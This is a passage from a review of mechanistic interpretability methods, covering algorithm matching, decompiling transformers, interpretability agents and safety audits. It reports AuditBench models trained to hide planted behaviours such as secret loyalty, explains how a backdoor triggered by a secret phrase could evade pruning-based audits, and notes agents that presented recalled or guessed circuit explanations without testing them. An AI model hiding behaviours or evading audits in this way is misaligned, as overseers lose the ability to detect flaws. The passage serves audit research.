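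4. Test inputs or swaps on which the remaining candidates disagree. Alam found that the scores used to pick out "bias heads" in one language model had a correlation of −0.95 with scores for the length of the response. Four further checks agreed, so the method seemed to have found heads that respond to length. In that data, however, biased answers were usually short and fair ones long.

Alam therefore asked the same questions with prompts that demanded long or short answers, which produced short fair answers and long biased ones. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, so the length explanation was wrong, although Alam had predicted it would hold. The result did not confirm the bias explanation either, because nearly every short answer that counted as biased named a social group and nearly every fair one did not. The experiment therefore could not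 separate bias from the mention of a group.

Alam's experiment needed only 240 responses. Finding inputs that separate the candidate algorithms is the difficult part. A catalog of executable entries makes this easier because a program can run two algorithms on thousands of inputs and swaps and keep the cases where they differ. If it finds none, the researcher should report both algorithms.

5. Report what the match leaves unexplained. This means stating which inputs, variables and parts of the network the explanation does not cover, and how well it did on each. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing on random or complete portions of the data and publishing the negative cases, so that nobody can select only the flattering examples. They cite the dispute over group multiplication as a reason to agree on such standards.

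Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, also recommend that researchers list the assumptions that connect their tests to their conclusions, such as the assumption that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. The sample was small and hand-picked, but it included several of the field's best-known papers. Listing the assumptions takes little more than writing time, and it often makes the headline result less impressive. Where a compact proof is feasible, the accuracy it guarantees gives a single figure for how much the explanation accounts for.

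These five steps cannot show which algorithm a network uses if the network contains too little evidence to distinguish the candidates. In the XOR network, a researcher could follow all five and still have two algorithms with a perfect score.

### When more than one explanation is good enough

Some philosophers of science would not mind that outcome. On the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues describe, an explanation has to be useful for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour, but it doesn't have to be the only one that fits. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

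The pragmatic view is right that having a unique explanation has no value by itself. If two explanations agree on every question that someone will ask, choosing between them takes effort and gains nothing. A person who wants to change a model's answer needs a direction that works, and it may not matter whether the model normally uses that direction. Makou and colleagues' circuits support this view because a researcher could study copying with any of several interchangeable circuits.

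The argument is weaker when two accounts agree only on the inputs already tested. Either description is good enough for someone who will only give Li and colleagues' permutation-tracking models sequences of the training length. But anyone planning to use longer sequences needs to know which algorithm the model runs, because models running the two algorithms fail at different lengths.

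## Automatic matching and its use in a safety audit

Researchers manually found most of the matches described so far, and checking for false matches adds work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers who automate interpretability assume this manual analysis is the bottleneck. In 2026, researchers automated extracting an algorithm from a network, testing whether two networks share an algorithm, and explaining the components of a circuit.

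### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues built a decompiler for small GPT-2-style transformers. It rewrites the whole network as a program, deletes the parts that aren't needed to produce the behaviour, and then compares what is left with a library of simple operations, rather than starting from a list of candidate algorithms.

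The programs are in a dialect called D-RASP. Every program starts with two variables, one recording the token at each position and the other recording the position itself. It builds everything else with four operations:

- *Select* scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one.
- *Aggregate* turns those scores into weights and averages a variable with them.
- *Element-wise operations* apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
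- *Project* turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

To see how the rewriting works, consider one attention head in the first layer. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be vectors that mark the token and position at place i with a single 1. The network multiplies them by embedding matrices E and P and adds the results, so the attention score between places i and j is

$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j + Pp_j)$$

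where Q and K produce the queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is

$$t_i^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j$$

The matrix in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token. Its entry for 14 and 23 measures how strongly a 14 attends to a 23. The other three terms give similar tables for the remaining combinations of tokens and positions. A reader can interpret the rows and columns of these tables, but seldom the individual dimensions of the residual stream.

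In later layers, the program needs a separate variable for every route by which information could have arrived, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became one with 16,201,616 lines.

The translation is exact only if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its own spread. The decompiler substitutes a learned constant for this spread and checks whether the network behaves as before, and decompilation fails if it doesn't.

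### Pruning the program and naming its parts

The decompiler shortens the program by giving each connection in the network a gate. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant, which removes any information about the input. An optimiser then adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

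The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original network's. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. The decompiler first prunes whole components, then the routes through them, and finally individual attention terms, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

Huang and colleagues tried many values of λ and kept the shortest program that agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The program has to agree at every position that counts towards the task, so one mismatched token in a long answer makes the whole input a miss. A program can still pass while disagreeing with the network on up to one input in ten.

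Finally, the decompiler tries to replace each remaining table or function with an entry from a library of primitives. One primitive attends to the previous position, another to any position with a matching token, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The decompiler accepts a replacement if the program still agrees closely enough with the network. This library is a small catalog of parts of algorithms, not whole ones.

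### A program for copying and one for sorting

One network learned to copy a list of numbers with no repeats. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it has to output 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. The decompiled program works as follows.

1. Every position looks at the position before it and stores the token there.
2. Every position then searches for a place where the stored token equals its own token, and fetches the token at that place.
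3. The program outputs the fetched token. If there is nothing to output, a built-in preference for the end marker decides.

Suppose that the network has just written the first number of its answer.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| Stored previous token | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |

Position 7 holds 14, and only position 3 has stored a 14, so the program fetches the token at position 3, which is 23, the correct next number. A special rule for the separator makes the program begin with the first number in the list.

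This is an induction head, a mechanism researchers had already found in language models and theorists had proposed for this task. Every part of the program matched a primitive. But if 14 appeared twice in the list, two places would have stored a 14, and nothing in the program would determine which one to use.

The sorting program was readable even though its main parts matched no primitive. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it has to output 4, 9, 10, 15. Its attention table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so after writing 9, the program attends mostly to 10 and less to 15. An MLP then keeps only the strongest candidate. When no larger number remains, attention spreads evenly, and the MLP turns this pattern into the end marker.

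The library has a primitive for keeping the largest entry, but that primitive doesn't cover the end marker, which may be why the decompiler rejected it. A person can still recognise something like selection sort, the textbook method that repeatedly picks the smallest remaining item. In this case the catalog would have been useful for naming the algorithm after the decompiler had extracted it.

A match can also become wrong as training continues. Huang and colleagues decompiled a network at two stages of training on lists where single numbers could repeat but pairs could not. The earlier program compared the last two tokens separately and added the scores. The later one used an MLP to combine three tokens into a single code. The network's accuracy barely changed between the two stages, so testing only its outputs would not have shown that the explanation needed replacing.

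### Which networks the decompiler could handle

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and the decompiler produced a program for all eight. It reduced both networks for the most frequent letter, including the one with 16,201,616 lines, to equivalent three-line programs. The other tasks were formal languages, where the network must predict which symbols may come next. Networks generalised on 14 of 17 languages, and the decompiler succeeded on nine of those 14. In these comparisons, it failed on every network that did not generalise to longer inputs.

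Huang and colleagues conclude that networks which generalise often contain simple programs. The link between generalisation and successful decompilation is strong but imperfect. In a separate experiment with ten random starts per task, two networks decompiled although none of the ten in their group generalised, while in another group all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. A failed decompilation is also hard to interpret. Layer normalisation was the obstacle for the five languages where networks generalised without yielding a program, and those networks may well contain a simple algorithm that the method cannot extract.

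The programs varied less than the circuits behind them. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter produced seven different pruned graphs but only one program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out each step. This fits Makou and colleagues' finding that different circuits can share one mechanism, and is a good reason for catalog entries to describe programs.

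In the published programs, primitives from the library replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. A person had to read the remaining tables and plots. In two cases the replacements made the program more readable but lowered its agreement with the network below the 90% threshold, from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%.

Nobody has yet decompiled a large language model in this way. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

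### Comparing two networks without explaining either

An auditor who understands one network may only need to know whether a new one works the same way. Sun and Toneva, whose hard-coded sorting and counting networks appeared earlier, designed their similarity score for this purpose. The score requires no description of either algorithm.

The method makes variants of each network by altering components that have no effect on the behaviour. A variant should still run the same algorithm as the original. The method then compares the networks' internal representations by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks A and B run different algorithms, A should be closer to its own variant than to B. If they run the same algorithm, B and A's variant should be equally likely to be closer to A.

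Each round makes this comparison once for A and once for B. If s is the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant over n rounds, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Suppose there are 20 rounds and therefore 40 comparisons. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 40 and the score is 0. If each network is closer to its own variant in half of the comparisons, s is 20 and the score is 1.

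Sun and Toneva applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the recipient-naming task from the previous section. Earlier researchers had found that circuits for this task are consistent within each family but differ between the two. The method's scores agreed with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, for models ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. On this evidence, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

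The saving is smaller than it sounds, because Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit to make the variants, and they took this from the earlier studies. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and the reason is unclear. In an audit, if a new model inherits a hidden flaw from an old one, a high score shows only that the two models are alike.

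Someone could also apply the method to a catalog by compiling each entry into a reference network, as Sun and Toneva did for their six algorithms, and comparing a newly trained network with all of them. Sun and Toneva have not shown that an ordinarily trained network would score high against a compiled version of its own algorithm, so this would need testing first.

### Agents that explain circuits

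Language model agents can plan experiments, write the code and revise their hypotheses. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave agents 84 circuits with known functions, all from the InterpBench collection of transformers trained to follow RASP programs. They told the agents which components belonged to each circuit and asked them to explain what each component does. The researchers' system, HyVE, tests each proposed role with an intervention and allows up to three hypotheses per component.

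| Model | Correct type of component | Correct overall task | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The component scores look better than they are because there were only five types, and one covered 72 of the 163 components. An agent that always chose that type would have scored 44%. When judges graded the written descriptions of each component, no model earned more than 59% of the available credit.

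Except for Qwen, the models rarely proposed a hypothesis that went beyond their observations. Most failures came later, when a plan tested only part of the hypothesis or the code crashed. Stronger models released since then will probably write fewer faulty scripts, but a badly designed test can run without errors and still not show whether the hypothesis is true.

Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, on 31 of the tasks without requiring it to follow their procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, about 77% of the time, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four others it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the network. Grading only the final answers would not have shown which explanations had been tested and which were plausible guesses.

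They then moved to a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini got seven wrong, mostly because it treated signals that correlate with the answer as evidence that a component helps produce it. This is the probing mistake from the three-number example at the start.

HyVE withholds the list of component types from its agent until the agent has settled on a hypothesis, because its designers thought the list would narrow the agent's reasoning, though they did not test this. If they are right, a catalog may be more useful for checking an agent's explanation than for suggesting one.

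A model that isn't given a written catalog can still use what it remembers from training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. Its explanations agreed fairly well with those of human experts. But when the researchers asked the model about the circuit for naming a recipient in GPT-2 small, it recited the layers, the heads and their roles without running any experiments. It also guessed a plausible mechanism for another task that it did not claim to recognise.

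Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experimental results at all by mixing them with shuffled versions of themselves. Accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent did depend on the evidence. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, since the agent might have been relying on memory or detecting the pattern despite the noise.

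The agent's disagreements with the experts were sometimes informative. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Everyone who used a catalog of known circuits would have received the original label.

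### What happens in an audit

In a safety audit, auditors investigate whether an AI system has hidden or unintended behaviours that could cause harm. They usually don't know what they are looking for, unlike the researchers in the sorting and addition experiments, who chose the task in advance.

Researchers measure how well auditing methods work by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right.

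The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not use the target's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confession. The average barely changed for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced success across all models to 22.3%.

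Some of these tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent often ignored the evidence, could not tell it from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A catalog might help with the last problem because it supplies hypotheses. However, those hypotheses are about algorithms, and no textbook algorithm resembles flattery or a secret loyalty.

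How a behaviour was planted also affects the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors using only the models' outputs succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). They found racial bias most easily, then gender bias, then age bias. Success rates from planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to whether auditors would find a flaw that arises by itself and that the model never mentions.

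None of these audits used algorithm matching. Any argument that it would help has to combine evidence from audits of vague behaviours with evidence from small networks whose algorithms are clear.

### Would a catalog save time?

Attribution graphs, the best-known method for tracing a language model's computation, take a lot of labour to use. Lindsey and colleagues, who used them in 2025 to trace 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each graph takes three hours to study, whether or not it gives insight, explaining one prompt takes about 12 hours on average.

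A catalog could plausibly reduce this, since its entries supply the predictions in advance. But the analyst also has to check for false matches, and some of that time is wasted if the network uses a method that nobody has listed.

None of these studies timed analysts working with and without a catalog, so the claim that a catalog saves time is an inference. The decompiler is some evidence against that claim, since it recovered short programs using only a library of parts. But it works only on small networks, and people still had to read most of its output.

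Agents would make the comparison fairly cheap to run. A researcher could give one group of agents a catalog and withhold it from another, then record the time, the cost and the number of wrong matches. Some of the test networks should run algorithms missing from the catalog. Otherwise the experiment would measure only how much the catalog helps when it contains the right algorithm.

### Predicting failures and giving guarantees

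Matching is easier to justify when it is used to predict failures, such as those involving lost carries in Quirke and Barez's addition network and heavy edges in He and colleagues' graph network.

In a similar example from the decompiler, a network had to check that brackets were balanced, with at most two open at once. The obvious method gives opening and closing brackets equal weight, but the extracted program gave them unequal weights and corrected for this in later steps. It was perfectly accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such an imbalance can cause errors on much longer strings. An auditor who saw the imbalance would therefore know to test longer strings.

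Guarantees are much harder to obtain. The compact proofs for group multiplication provided them, but only for small networks with one hidden layer. The decompiler's first step is exact when layer normalisation is linear, but every later step depends on a sample of inputs, which is a serious weakness in an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, when a secret phrase appears. A program that ignores the phrase would have only 0.001 percentage points lower agreement with the model, so it would still pass. Pruning would probably also delete the components responsible for the misbehaviour, because they do nothing on almost all of the sampled inputs.

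The auditor would then have a short, readable program that accurately describes everything except the behaviour that mattered. Searching the deleted parts for anything that could become active would be a sensible extra step. An auditor who skips it should report those parts as unexamined.

Lan and colleagues argue that companies and regulators make little use of mechanistic findings in areas such as medicine because they cannot certify the findings. A catalog match would face the same objection unless the auditor also published the null tests and the cases the match failed to explain.

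### Behaviours with and without a specification

Some behaviours, such as sorting a list, adding two doses of a drug or checking whether a date has passed, have a crisp specification, meaning that the right output is defined for every input. An auditor can list algorithms for such a task, derive their intermediate values and test whether the model computes them. If a hospital used a language model to add up doses, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the model has a general method for carrying digits or a collection of rules with gaps.

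Deception has no such specification. A model deceives someone if it tries to make them believe something it represents as false. The same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents and why it produced the sentence. Without an algorithm for deciding when to deceive, an auditor has nothing to compare the network with in an interchange intervention.

Auditors can still use probes and steering directions for such behaviours, or ask the model many varied questions, which worked best in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits. None of these methods requires an algorithm, but they provide less detail. A probe for dishonesty, for example, might show that something is wrong but not how the model produces it.

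Matching might still find parts of a deceptive mechanism. A model that behaves well until a certain date has to compare dates, and comparison can be specified precisely. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months as for ordinary numbers, so a hidden rule might also rely on a general mechanism. But a harmless model also compares dates to answer calendar questions, so an auditor who found the comparison would have a place to intervene but would still have to discover what the model does with the result.
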